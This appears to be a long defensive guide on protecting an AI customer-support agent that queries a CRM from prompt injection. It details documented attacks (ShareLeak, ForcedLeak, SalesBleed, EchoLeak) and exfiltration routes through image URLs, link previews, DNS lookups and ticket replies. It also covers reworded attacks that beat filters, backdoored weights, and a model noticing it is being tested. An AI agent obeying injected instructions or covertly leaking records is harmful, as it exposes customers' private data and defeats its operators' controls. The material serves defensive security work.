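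Rate limits, which cap the number of runs or records per hour or day, are the weakest option because an attacker who waits can still get everything. An attacker can easily avoid a limit on each sender by using many addresses. A limit on the whole agent is harder to avoid, but an attacker can use up the day's allowance and leave real customers without answers.

These options work well together. For example, a firm that cannot verify every sender could use templates with few fields and a low row limit for unverified senders.

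### How long it would take to copy the database

Suppose an attacker sends the invented firm 50 hostile emails a day. Each email starts one run, every attempt succeeds, no record comes back twice, and nobody notices. Without limits, each run returns 100 records, which is Zenity's estimate for rows of a file, applied here to CRM records. The time needed is then:

days = 40,000 ÷ (records per email × emails per day)

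| Limit on lookups | Emails to copy everything | Days at 50 emails a day | Records lost in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (100 records per email) | 400 | 8 | 35,000 |
| 5 records per run | 8,000 | 160 | 1,750 |
| 1 record per run, any customer | 40,000 | 800 | 350 |
| Verified sender's own record only | Not possible | Not possible | 1 at most |

Most of these assumptions favour the attacker. If only one attempt in four succeeded, the attack would take 640 days instead of 160. But the attacker could also send more than 50 emails a day, and at 500 a day the attack would take only 16 days, even with the five-record limit. A row limit therefore needs to be combined with a rate limit.

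The five-record limit slows a theft, which helps only if the firm is watching for one. A firm that discovers the theft after a week has to notify 1,750 customers instead of 35,000. This is a real improvement, but it is still a serious breach. If nobody is checking, an attacker can copy the complete customer database in only 160 days.

When the CRM returns only the verified sender's own record, a customer who attacks the agent can get only their own record, however many emails they send. To get other customers' records, they would have to take over each customer's mailbox or portal account.

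### Jobs that need many records

Some jobs need more records than these limits allow. A sales report, a renewal forecast or a search for duplicate accounts would be wrong if it used only five records. Raising the support agent's limits for them would give every stranger who emails the firm a route to the whole database. These jobs need a separate agent that has its own login and no access to the public inbox, and that is started by an employee or on a schedule.

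The model often doesn't need individual records. The CRM can add up sales by region and give the model a dozen totals to write about. A fixed query template is enough for this, and it keeps customers' names and messages out of the context window.

A report on why customers complain is harder to secure, because the agent has to read thousands of case notes in the customers' own words. Those notes always expose it to private data and untrusted text together, so under Meta's rule it should not send anything outside the firm on its own. It can give the report to the employee who asked for it, preferably as plain text, because links and images can also leak data, as the EchoLeak flaw showed.

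## Keeping hostile instructions away from the agent

Limits on lookups reduce what an attacker can take, but the hostile email still works. A firm can also try to keep such emails from starting the agent, and make the model less likely to obey the ones that do. The five common defences, in roughly the order they apply to a message, are a rule about who can start a run, checks on form fields, markers around untrusted text, a classifier that looks for injections, and the model's training.

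### Deciding who can start a run

A trigger rule starts the agent only for approved senders. Ordinary code applies the rule before the model receives any text, so instructions in an email cannot override it. Zenity's attack would have ended with the first email if the test agent had accepted mail only from known clients.

The invented firm has to accept mail from new customers, but it can choose which agent handles an unknown sender's email. Mail from an address on file could go to the agent that has the CRM lookup, provided the mail server confirms the sending domain. All other mail could go to a second agent that has only the firm's price list and public policies. Someone who isn't yet a customer has no record to look up, so this would mostly inconvenience existing customers who write from a private address. They would have to use the customer portal or wait for an employee.

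A sender rule fails if an attacker has taken over a customer's mailbox. It also covers only incoming email, so it does nothing about text from strangers that is already in the CRM or that arrives another way. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* lists web chat, Teams, email inboxes, SharePoint forms and a programming interface as sources of text for Copilot Studio agents, and notes that the default configuration does not require web-chat users to sign in.

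### Form fields and the ShareLeak flaw

A web form gives the firm more control than an inbox, because the firm decides what each field accepts. Code can reject a licence count that isn't a whole number or an account number of the wrong length, and customers can pick the type of problem from a menu. Fields like these can't hold an instruction. But customers with unusual problems need to explain them, so most forms also have a comments box. Validation is little use there, because a hostile instruction is ordinary language, with no forbidden characters.

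In November 2025 Capsule Security, a start-up that sells protection for AI agents, found a flaw of this kind in Copilot Studio and named it ShareLeak. The flaw involved SharePoint, Microsoft's product for sharing files and lists within a company, which can also collect form entries from the public. In the attack described by CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), someone typed instructions into a form's comments field. Copilot Studio joined that text to the agent's system instructions, and the model treated it as if it came from the company using the agent. The agent then searched the SharePoint lists it could reach, collected customer data such as names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed it to the attacker.

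Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the data still got out, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026). Data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material on its way out, did not trigger, because the email went through an Outlook action that the agent had permission to use. To prevent a leak, a warning has to stop the agent's run or hold the email.

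Capsule found the flaw on 24 November 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, 52 days after the discovery. Microsoft applied the patch on its side, so customers had nothing to install. A week after the patch, Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2026-21520 in the public register of software flaws. Capsule released its findings on 15 April.

The register entry, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or "high". The score reflects an attack that is easy to carry out over the network, needs no account or user action, and exposes confidential data without altering it. In January, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment, in which it listed no exploitation but judged that attackers could automate the attack.

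Microsoft also classified the flaw as command injection, a close relative of SQL injection. David C's warning about comparing prompt injection with SQL injection applies here. The category's official description refers to "special elements" that a program failed to neutralise, but a comment in plain English doesn't contain any special elements.

Capsule had a commercial reason to promote its discovery, because it announced $7 million in funding the day it published. Microsoft's entry is good evidence that the flaw was real and serious, but the account of the ignored warning comes from Capsule's own tests.

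On the same day, Capsule described a similar attack, which it named PipeLeak, on Salesforce's Agentforce. The hostile text arrived through a public form for sales leads, and the agent followed it when an employee asked for a review of the lead. Restricting who can start a run would not have helped, because the employee was an approved user. The invented firm could reduce this kind of exposure by using menus for its most common requests, so that many runs contain no free text from the customer.

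### Marking untrusted text

ShareLeak worked by mixing a comment with the agent's instructions, so an obvious remedy is to separate the two and label them. The usual method wraps any text from an outsider or a tool in special markers and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Another method repeats the user's original request after each tool result to remind the model of its task. Both are easy to add and use little extra context. Their weakness, as with role labels, is that they rely on the model to apply them.

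The security company Reco tested a Salesforce CRM agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The system prompt told the model to treat the contents of record fields as data and to flag any instructions in them. Reco planted an instruction in a sales lead, and the agent obeyed it while preparing a follow-up for the user, searching for a different company's deals. This is one incident without a success rate, but it shows that such a rule can fail even with a 2026 model.

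Researchers often measure attack success rates with AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2024. It simulates agents that work in an office suite, in Slack, at a bank and in travel booking. It has 97 ordinary user tasks, such as adding an event to a calendar, and a separate set of attacker goals, such as stealing card details. Each of its 629 security tests combines a task with a goal by planting the attacker's text in data that the agent may read during the task. AgentDojo also measures how often the agent still completes the user's task, because an agent that refuses to do anything would resist every attack but be useless.

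*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei et al., 2025) uses the 16 user tasks in the banking part of AgentDojo. AgentDojo's existing attacks could steal only data in the attacker-controlled content itself. The paper adds four attacks that tell the agent to email out personal data it saw earlier in the run, which is much closer to the theft of CRM records.

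The tests covered six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Llama 4. Most leaked data in around 20% of tests, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. The results depended heavily on the kind of data requested. A request for only the user's password failed against every model except Llama 4, but a request that left out the password succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93% of the time. This is a problem for CRMs, which mostly contain the kinds of data the models leaked, such as addresses and account details.

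The researchers then added defences to GPT-4o. Markers around tool results reduced successful attacks, but the agent completed fewer of its ordinary tasks. Repeating the user's request cut the attack success rate to zero on the 16 tasks. But when the researchers added 32 more banking tasks, that defence lost most of its effect, and none of AgentDojo's built-in defences prevented every leak.

All six models are now old, so these rates are out of date. But the change between the two sets of tasks is still a good reason to distrust a perfect score on a small test.

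### Classifiers that look for injections

An injection classifier is often a small language model, separate from the agent's model, that estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system can stop the run or withhold the text from the agent. AgentDojo includes a classifier from the company ProtectAI.

In the banking study, ProtectAI's classifier blocked every attack on the original 16 tasks, and it was the only defence that didn't reduce how much ordinary work the agent completed. On the larger set of tasks, it still blocked nearly all attacks, but the agent completed substantially fewer tasks. A classifier that halts a run whenever it finds something suspicious will also halt some runs that contain no attack.

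If the invented firm's support inbox receives 500 honest emails a day and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, five customers a day have to wait for an employee. Some normal requests look like attacks. For example, a customer might ask the firm to disregard an earlier message and send the invoice to a new address. The firm can raise the threshold to delay fewer customers, but more attacks will get through.

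Attackers can also reword an email until the classifier lets it through. Willison notes that the EchoLeak attack began by getting past Microsoft's classifier. Zenity, writing for the Cloud Security Alliance, believes Microsoft's 2025 fix blocked the specific emails it had reported.

ShareLeak is a good reason to stop the whole run when the classifier flags a message, and to pass that message to an employee. The agent should not send an automatic reply in the meantime, because a reply helps an attacker work out which version of an email got through.

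### Training models to resist, and the framing gap

Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. One published method, SecAlign, uses pairs of responses to the same injected text and trains the model to prefer the response that ignores the injection over the one that obeys it. A firm that buys access to a model benefits from such training without doing any work, but can do little to improve it. The training is also less reliable against attacks that differ from the training examples.

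Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested how much an attack's wording matters. They gave an agent a made-up secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted server, and then had it summarise a web page that the attacker controlled. They first tried ten types of attack in overt language, and GPT-4o refused every time. They then reworded one type so that leaking the secret looked like a routine part of the task, but kept the data and the theft the same.

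| Model | Success of overt attacks | Success of the reworded set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

The averages understate the problem, because an attacker can use whichever version works best. Two of the rewordings succeeded against GPT-4o in all 20 trials, although the plain version of the same attack never worked. One of those two never worked on GPT-4o mini, so a firm can't assume an attack that fails on one model will fail on another.

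Small changes in wording also mattered a great deal. Five paraphrases of one successful attack had success rates from 0% to 100%, and an attacker who tried three of them would have had about a 96% chance of success. Inventing a new attack was much harder. The researchers wrote 13, and all of them failed in 130 trials. The main danger is therefore that someone publishes a working attack and others adapt it.

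The agent's instructions to protect the secret made little difference. When Rahman and Kim removed them, the success rate of the reworded attacks rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. They conclude that the attacks worked because the model took the attacker's text as part of its task, not because they overcame its caution. A much broader rule against revealing the secret in any form stopped the attacks, but a version that listed particular methods without the general prohibition let 48.8% through.

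SecAlign did poorly too. It blocked a standard injection in all 20 trials but let through 32.5% of the reworded attacks. With the web page in a separate channel for untrusted text, 38.8% got through, compared with 21.2% for the same model with no defence. The researchers warn that results varied too much between runs to rank these three figures. So the test gives no sign that the defences helped, though it doesn't show that they made things worse.

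A classifier performed far better. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini only to judge whether a page contained instructions to disclose or transmit a secret, and it flagged all 80 pages in the attack set and none of the clean ones. The same small model had leaked the secret in most trials when it was summarising. This is a strong result for separate classifiers, but the researchers had told this one what to look for and regard its perfect score as an upper limit.

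The study used fairly weak models and an agent that took only one step. When Rahman and Kim tried some of the attacks on the ChatGPT product, none succeeded in 48 trials, and they could not tell which of its protections was responsible. But ChatGPT does not resist every wording. In *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*, Yang, Na and Choi (2026) got it to follow planted instructions in 121 of 168 attempts (about 72%) with their own injection technique, compared with 4 of 136 (about 3%) with an older one. Following an instruction is a lower bar than leaking data, but they also got ChatGPT to leak a fictitious birthday in a separate demonstration.

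Microsoft 365 Copilot had a similar weakness. On 3 December 2026, researchers at Cato Networks, some of whom had found EchoLeak, published ReLeak, a set of three new ways to steal data from Copilot with a hostile email. According to Cato's report, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement.

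Microsoft's injection protections failed to stop attacks that used three flaws in Copilot, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). Microsoft patched the flaws between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. The researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts, so trying many wordings no longer takes much human effort.

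### What the resistance figures measure

Some developers publish injection test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, the model had the lowest attack success rates of the several models compared. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the card's results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. It uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios involving coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, according to *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026).

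The table also includes results for two earlier Anthropic models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat. The tests differ, so only the two results from Gray Swan's 28 scenarios are directly comparable.

| Model and date | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
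| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Gray Swan's 28 scenarios | Not quoted | 20.0% within 15 |

On the July benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5. Muse Spark, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 16.5%. In an older comparison, from November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's test, where attack success rates against rival models reached 92%. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, published the July comparison, but an outside company designed the benchmark.

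The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without any safeguards, but did badly with a graphical interface. None of the published figures covers a support agent that reads a public inbox and queries a CRM. A firm should look for tool-use results for the exact model it runs, and use them more to choose between models than to estimate its own risk. Fable 5 had an attack success rate of only 2.8% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, yet it obeyed the planted instruction in Reco's CRM test.

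Later Anthropic models may be better still. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the outside benchmark for indirect injection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the next version, from November 2026, said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was in a test. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. That concern is about its behaviour in general, but it could also apply to injection tests.

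### How far to rely on filtering

The argument for filtering is that it lowers the success rate of attacks for very little money. In Anthropic's browser test, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, and none succeeded in 129 scenarios with safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* rightly treats this as a major advance. But the safeguards both scan what the model reads and use a second classifier to review risky actions before they happen, so the improvement can't be credited to input filtering alone.

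Filters work particularly well against copied attacks, such as the templates that Forcepoint found on several websites. A filter can also alert the firm to attacks it might otherwise miss.

Relying on filters is risky because attackers can try as often as they like. Sending another email to a public inbox takes little effort, and a support agent's replies can help the attacker improve the next one. With Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the chance of a successful attack through a graphical interface within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still too high to rely on. Newer models would probably do much better, but OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved.

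The fictional firm should use a model that resists hostile instructions and a classifier that detects them, because both are cheap and would stop many attacks. It should still assume that a hostile email will eventually get through, and set the agent's permissions accordingly.

Rahman and Kim reached a similar conclusion from their tests. Two defences stopped every reworded attack: a fixed list of permitted destinations, and a design in which the part of the agent that read the web page had no access to the secret.

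## Restricting where the agent can send data

A fixed list of permitted destinations worked in Rahman and Kim's tests because the code enforcing it did not have to detect attacks. But their agent had only one legitimate destination. A support agent has to write to thousands of customers, including new ones, so the invented firm needs a rule that checks more than the address. The firm also has to block several routes for data that don't look like sending.

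### Choosing a rule for email recipients

The firm has the least protection if the model fills in the recipient, as it did in Zenity's test agent.

An approved-domain list lets the agent send email only to addresses at certain domains (the part after the @ sign). The invented firm would have to list its customers' domains, and a customer such as a small dental practice may well use a free email provider. Approving that provider's domain would let the agent email anyone with an account there, including the attacker. Even a list of company domains would not stop a dishonest customer from collecting other customers' records, because the list doesn't restrict whose data an email contains.

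The builder types a hard-coded recipient's address into the configuration, so hostile text cannot change it. This suits an agent that only passes requests to a support team. The hypothetical firm could have its agent send every draft to a shared support mailbox, but an employee would then have to forward each one, effectively approving every email by hand.

Under a reply-to-sender rule, code copies the recipient's address from the incoming email, and the model cannot choose another. This helps when someone other than the sender wrote the hostile text, for instance in an old case note, because the attacker then receives nothing. The rule fails in the running example because the attacker is the sender: a stranger writes to the support inbox, the agent retrieves a hundred customer records, and the reply goes to the stranger with those records in it.

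Allowing the agent to reply only to the sender would not have prevented the leak in one of Costello's ServiceNow tests either. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, the agents emailed a ticket's author sensitive data from someone else's ticket.

The rule therefore has to tie the data to the person entitled to it. For example, code can note which customer account each CRM record the agent reads during a run belongs to. When the model asks to send an email, the code fills in the contact address on file for that account. If the agent has read records from two unrelated accounts during the run, the code refuses to send the email and passes the case to an employee. This is a simple form of labelling data with its permitted readers.

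| Recipient rule | What a stranger who hijacks the agent can receive | Can the agent answer the dental practice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | Everything the agent retrieved | Yes |
| Approved domains | Everything, if the stranger has an address at an approved domain | Only if the practice's domain is on the list |
| Hard-coded internal address | Nothing by email | Only through an employee |
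| Reply to sender | Everything the agent retrieved | Yes |
| Address on file for the account whose data the agent read | Nothing by email | Yes, at the address on file |

Under the last rule, if a stranger got the agent to fetch the dental practice's record, the only result would be a puzzling email to the practice. Rewording the data wouldn't help the stranger, because the code checks which records the agent read, not what it wrote.

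If the agent can edit contact details, an attacker can get around the rule by asking it to change the practice's address and then requesting the invoice, so changes of address need a separate check. The rule also has to cover the CC and BCC fields and any data the agent remembers from earlier runs. It will inconvenience customers who write from a private address, but this is worth accepting because the rule closes the most direct route for a leak.

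### Scanning outgoing mail

The firm can also inspect what each email contains. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) calls this content control, as opposed to destination control, which limits where data may go. A content scanner looks for recognisable material, such as passwords or card numbers.

Most CRM data is harder to recognise than a card number, which has a fixed format, because company names and deal sizes are ordinary words and numbers. The firm can get better results by comparing each outgoing email with its customer list and holding any message to one customer that contains another customer's email address. This check would probably have caught Zenity's theft.

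A slightly more careful attacker can tell the model to change the form of the data so that it no longer matches the pattern the scanner looks for. The model can write a phone number in words, translate or summarise a case note, or encode the text as a string of characters that looks random but that anyone can convert back. In one case in MITRE's catalogue, researchers moved data from a compromised computer through the web-browsing functions of Grok and Microsoft Copilot. When safeguards blocked some of their prompts, they encoded or encrypted the data to make it harder to identify.

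Some filters also miss leaks because they don't check what the agent sends. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), researchers tampered with a model so that it put encoded private data from its memory into web requests. Several defences, including the filtering tools NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, had almost no effect on the leak. They searched the material the agent retrieved for hostile patterns, while the data was leaving in the inputs of a tool call.

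The paper recommends checking those inputs for long, random-looking strings and for text taken from the agent's memory. Support replies rarely need such strings, so the invented firm could block them with little disruption. That would stop most encoded data but not a translated summary. An attacker can also divide the data into pieces too short to look suspicious, which *Silent Egress* (2026) calls sharded exfiltration. Limiting the total volume an agent can send slows this method.

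Attachments are even harder to inspect. Images and audio can hide much more data than text with the same apparent content. The timing, size or order of messages can also carry information. The invented firm's agent only answers questions in writing, so the firm can remove the agent's ability to attach files.

Another option is to keep the data from the model. Salesforce can replace names, phone numbers and other sensitive details with placeholders before it sends a prompt to the language model, according to PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk*. The model then can't encode those details, because it never receives them. Masking only works for details the model doesn't need, such as phone numbers when the question is about an invoice.

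Scanning is useful against careless attacks and mistakes, such as a reply that includes the wrong customer's invoice. But it is a poor substitute for a recipient rule, because the attacker chooses the form of the data and needs only one that the scanner misses.

### How a web address carries data

An agent can leak data without an email tool because other software acts on what the agent writes. The leak usually happens through a web address. One part of the address names a server, and the rest, which can contain almost any text, specifies what to fetch. The server normally logs that text. If a hijacked agent writes an address that points to the attacker's server and includes a customer's details, any program that opens the address sends those details to the attacker, even if the server returns nothing.

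An ordinary link sends data only if someone clicks it. MITRE also lists an attack on Slack's AI assistant in which the link appeared in a fake error message asking the user to sign in again. The link's address contained the user's API key.

An image can leak data without a click, because the browser requests it as soon as it displays the agent's answer. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against a Bing agent in June 2023, according to Zenity. EchoLeak, which Aim Labs published two years later, used the same route in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had restricted which sites Copilot could load images from, so the researchers sent the request through an allowed Microsoft Teams address, which fetched the attacker's address for them.

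A request for an image can leak data even if the image doesn't exist. In the attack on Lenovo's support chatbot, a failed image request delivered the session cookie to the attacker.

An email that follows the recipient rule can still leak data through an image. Suppose an attacker has planted instructions in a case note on the dental practice's record. The agent replies to the practice at the correct email address, but adds an image hosted on the attacker's server, with details from the record in the image's URL. When the office manager opens the email, the mail program may load the image and send those details to the attacker. The same could happen when the account owner opens their copy. Plain-text email prevents this if code also removes any URL the firm has not approved. Otherwise, some security software could still send the details by opening links to check them.

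### Link previews and domain-name lookups

Chat services such as Slack and Discord fetch a posted link to show its title and a picture. Willison (2024) points out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that a hijacked chatbot could therefore leak private data by posting a link, even if nobody clicks it. Developers can turn off previews for the messages their own apps post to Slack.

*Silent Egress* measured a similar weakness in a local test system where software automatically previewed web addresses. The attacker caused an unintended outgoing request with a probability of about 0.89, while the assistant's visible answer stayed harmless. That figure applies to one test set-up, but the result is a good reason not to judge an agent's safety by its replies. Checking network traffic was more informative and produced no false alarms in the control runs.

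Domain-name lookups are easier to overlook. Before a computer connects to a server, it sends the server's name to a program called a resolver, which finds the matching numerical address. The resolver may have to forward the request to a name server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can see which names people look up within the domain. If a name includes stolen data, the owner receives that data even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

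*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent whose tools ran in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the network. A gateway blocked direct web connections but allowed and logged DNS lookups. The secret got out through the lookups, and the attacker could reconstruct it from the name server's log. The harmful behaviour came from altered model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, rather than from a hostile email. If outbound limits cover lookups, they also help when someone has tampered with the model, because they don't depend on the model behaving correctly.

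A domain name holds much less text than an email, so copying a whole CRM this way would take many lookups, but copying one customer's details would take only a few. The invented firm can prevent this by using a resolver that answers only for the few domain names its agent's tools need.

### Replies in the attacker's own ticket

An attacker can use a help desk to collect data without any connection to an outside server. In Cato's attack on Jira Service Management, which MITRE lists as AML.CS0039, the attacker collected the data through their own ticket. The tools ran with the support engineer's permissions, so the agent could copy in details that the attacker had no right to see (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025, *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*).

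This is reply-to-sender through a ticket instead of an email. A list of approved web addresses would not have helped, because the data stayed in Atlassian's software until the attacker viewed the ticket. Code can apply the email rule to tickets by turning a public reply into an internal note unless every record the agent has read belongs to the customer who submitted the ticket.

Waizel and colleagues suggest blocking tool calls that create, add or edit something, or raising an alert when they occur. Cato sells a product that does this. Blocking all such calls would also stop the agent from answering tickets, so the firm using the agent would have to distinguish fields that customers can see from those that only staff can see.

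### ForcedLeak and the $5 domain

Two attacks on Salesforce's Agentforce, about a year apart, combined several of these routes. Noma Security, which sells protection for AI systems, found the first, named it ForcedLeak, and reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025.

The attack started with Web-to-Lead, a Salesforce feature that adds entries from a public form to the CRM. Noma put instructions in the form's description field, which can hold up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. That is enough room to hide instructions in an ordinary-looking enquiry. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead. The agent did so, but it also followed the hidden instructions, searching the CRM and putting the results into the address of an image.

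Salesforce guarded against this with a content security policy, which lists the sites from which the browser may load material. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. The browser would still treat it as an approved destination under its new owner. The Hacker News reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10 and affected any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead turned on.

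An attacker could have reached data including customers' contact details, sales pipeline data, internal communications and historical records, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

Salesforce acknowledged Noma's report on 31 July and took back control of the expired domain. On 8 September, 42 days after Noma's report, it began enforcing a list of approved addresses, called Trusted URLs, for the output of its AI agents. Salesforce described the list as a "crucial defense-in-depth control" for cases where an injection has already succeeded. That description is fair, because the list doesn't stop the model from following hostile text. Noma published its findings on 25 September.

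Salesforce would not tell The Register (2025) whether anyone had abused the flaw or obtained sensitive data. This left customers without assurance that no data had been stolen, though the refusal is not evidence of a theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* advises customers to search their leads for unusual instructions.

### SalesBleed and the misread address

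Before the employee sees the agent's answer, Salesforce's new control replaces any address that is not on the Trusted URLs list with a short notice, so the browser cannot load that address. PromptArmor says this also covers addresses inside HTML code. It describes the protection for Agentforce's chat window in the Salesforce web app, and notes that tool calls need other defences. An agent with an email tool could still send records to a stranger.

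On 1 June 2026, less than nine months after introducing the control, Salesforce received a report from Zenity describing a way to bypass it. As before, the attack, which Zenity named SalesBleed, began with a Web-to-Lead entry and took effect when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. The agent then read the CRM's Leads and Accounts tables and put the results into an image URL.

This time the flaw was in Salesforce's check, not in the approved list. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the check mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so the software that checked the answer and the browser that displayed it interpreted the same text differently. The check let through an address that the browser treated as an image to load.

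Infosecurity Magazine describes data leaving through domain-name lookups, while Antipov describes a request to the attacker's server. The two accounts are compatible because a browser normally looks up a server's name before requesting an image from it.

Agentforce could also display a message that security policies had blocked the content even though the request had already gone out. An employee who saw the message would reasonably believe the protection had worked.

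In Zenity's demonstration, the attack extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. Zenity notes that an attacker could have requested anything the agent's query tool could access, which in a typical CRM includes accounts and contacts. The planted lead stayed in the CRM, so any later request about it could trigger the attack again.

In a second version, the agent posted a link in Slack, and Slack's preview function fetched it and delivered the data. Zenity also found that Agentforce could reply in Slack threads without asking for confirmation or clearly showing who had prompted the message. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages that appeared to come from a trusted company agent.

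Salesforce fixed the address check on 18 August, 78 days after the report. According to Antipov, that fix was confirmed on 19 August and the fixes for the whole chain on 21 September. Risky actions in Slack now require the user's confirmation by default. Zenity published the attack on 24 September, and neither Antipov nor Infosecurity Magazine mentions a real victim.

### Maintaining and enforcing the list

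An approved list can fail if its entries go out of date. In ForcedLeak, the browser enforced Salesforce's list, but nobody had noticed that a domain on it had expired. Whoever maintains such a list should record why each domain is on it and who owns it, check that its registration is current, and delete it when the firm no longer needs it. Noma told the Salesforce news site Salesforce Ben that Salesforce's additional controls were meant to keep its trusted domains maintained.

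A current entry can still be too broad. PromptArmor advises against wildcards, which approve a whole group of addresses at once, if they cover sites where outsiders can publish material. It also recommends blocking images from approved domains unless the agent needs to display them. EchoLeak is a reason to check whether each approved service will fetch other addresses on request, since approving one that does may let the agent send data to any server on the internet.

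SalesBleed succeeded because Salesforce checked the text before another program interpreted it. A firm should enforce the list where the connection is made, because the actual destination is known by then. Checking the text earlier is useful only as an extra layer. The right place to enforce the list depends on the route, because the firm does not control every program that opens a connection.

| Route | What makes the connection | Where to enforce the limit |
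|---|---|---|
| Email | The firm's mail system | Code that fills in the recipient from the CRM |
| Image in an answer to an employee | The employee's browser | The browser's content security policy, with outside images blocked |
| Image in an email to a customer | The customer's mail program | The firm's email tool, which should send plain text only |
| Link preview | The chat service | The setting that turns off previews for the agent's messages |
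| Lookup by one of the agent's tools | The resolver | A resolver that answers only for approved names |
| Ticket reply | No outside connection by the agent | Code that checks whose records the agent has read |

A network gateway can enforce the list for the agent's own tools, but traffic doesn't pass through it when Slack's servers fetch a preview or a customer opens an image at home. In those cases, the firm has to control what the agent can post or send.

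The invented firm can keep its list of permitted connections very short, because its support agent needs to connect only to the CRM, the mail system and the service that runs the model. Salesforce has a harder task because its customers use Agentforce for many different jobs. If the firm's customers need a link to the help centre or the payment page, code can add it after the model writes the email.

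## Keeping untrusted text from deciding what tools do

Limits on outgoing email control where data goes, but the model still chooses which tools to call after reading a stranger's message. A hijacked support agent could cancel a customer's contract without sending anything. Developers can prevent this by not letting any model that has read untrusted text choose tools. Even if the model then fails to recognise an attack, it can do little harm.

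*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs of this kind. In all six, once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard, but they think an agent with a narrow job can. The invented firm's agent only answers support questions, so it is a good candidate for these designs.

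### Fixed workflows

In the simplest design, the model responds to a request by choosing one action from a list the developer wrote, and never receives the result of that action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer-service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order, or direct the customer to the settings page for passwords or payment details. A hostile message can cause the model to choose the wrong action, but every action on the list should be safe. However, the chatbot can't help with requests the developer didn't foresee.

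In another design, the system deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the system then deletes the message, including the discount instruction. The model writes the quote from the query's results.

The invented firm could combine the two:

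1. Code verifies the sender and finds their account.
2. A model without tools reads the email and picks a topic from a menu, such as "invoice", "renewal date" or "other".
3. Code runs the prepared CRM query for that topic and that account.
4. A second model call writes a reply from the topic and the query's results, without seeing the email.
5. Code sends the reply to the address on file.

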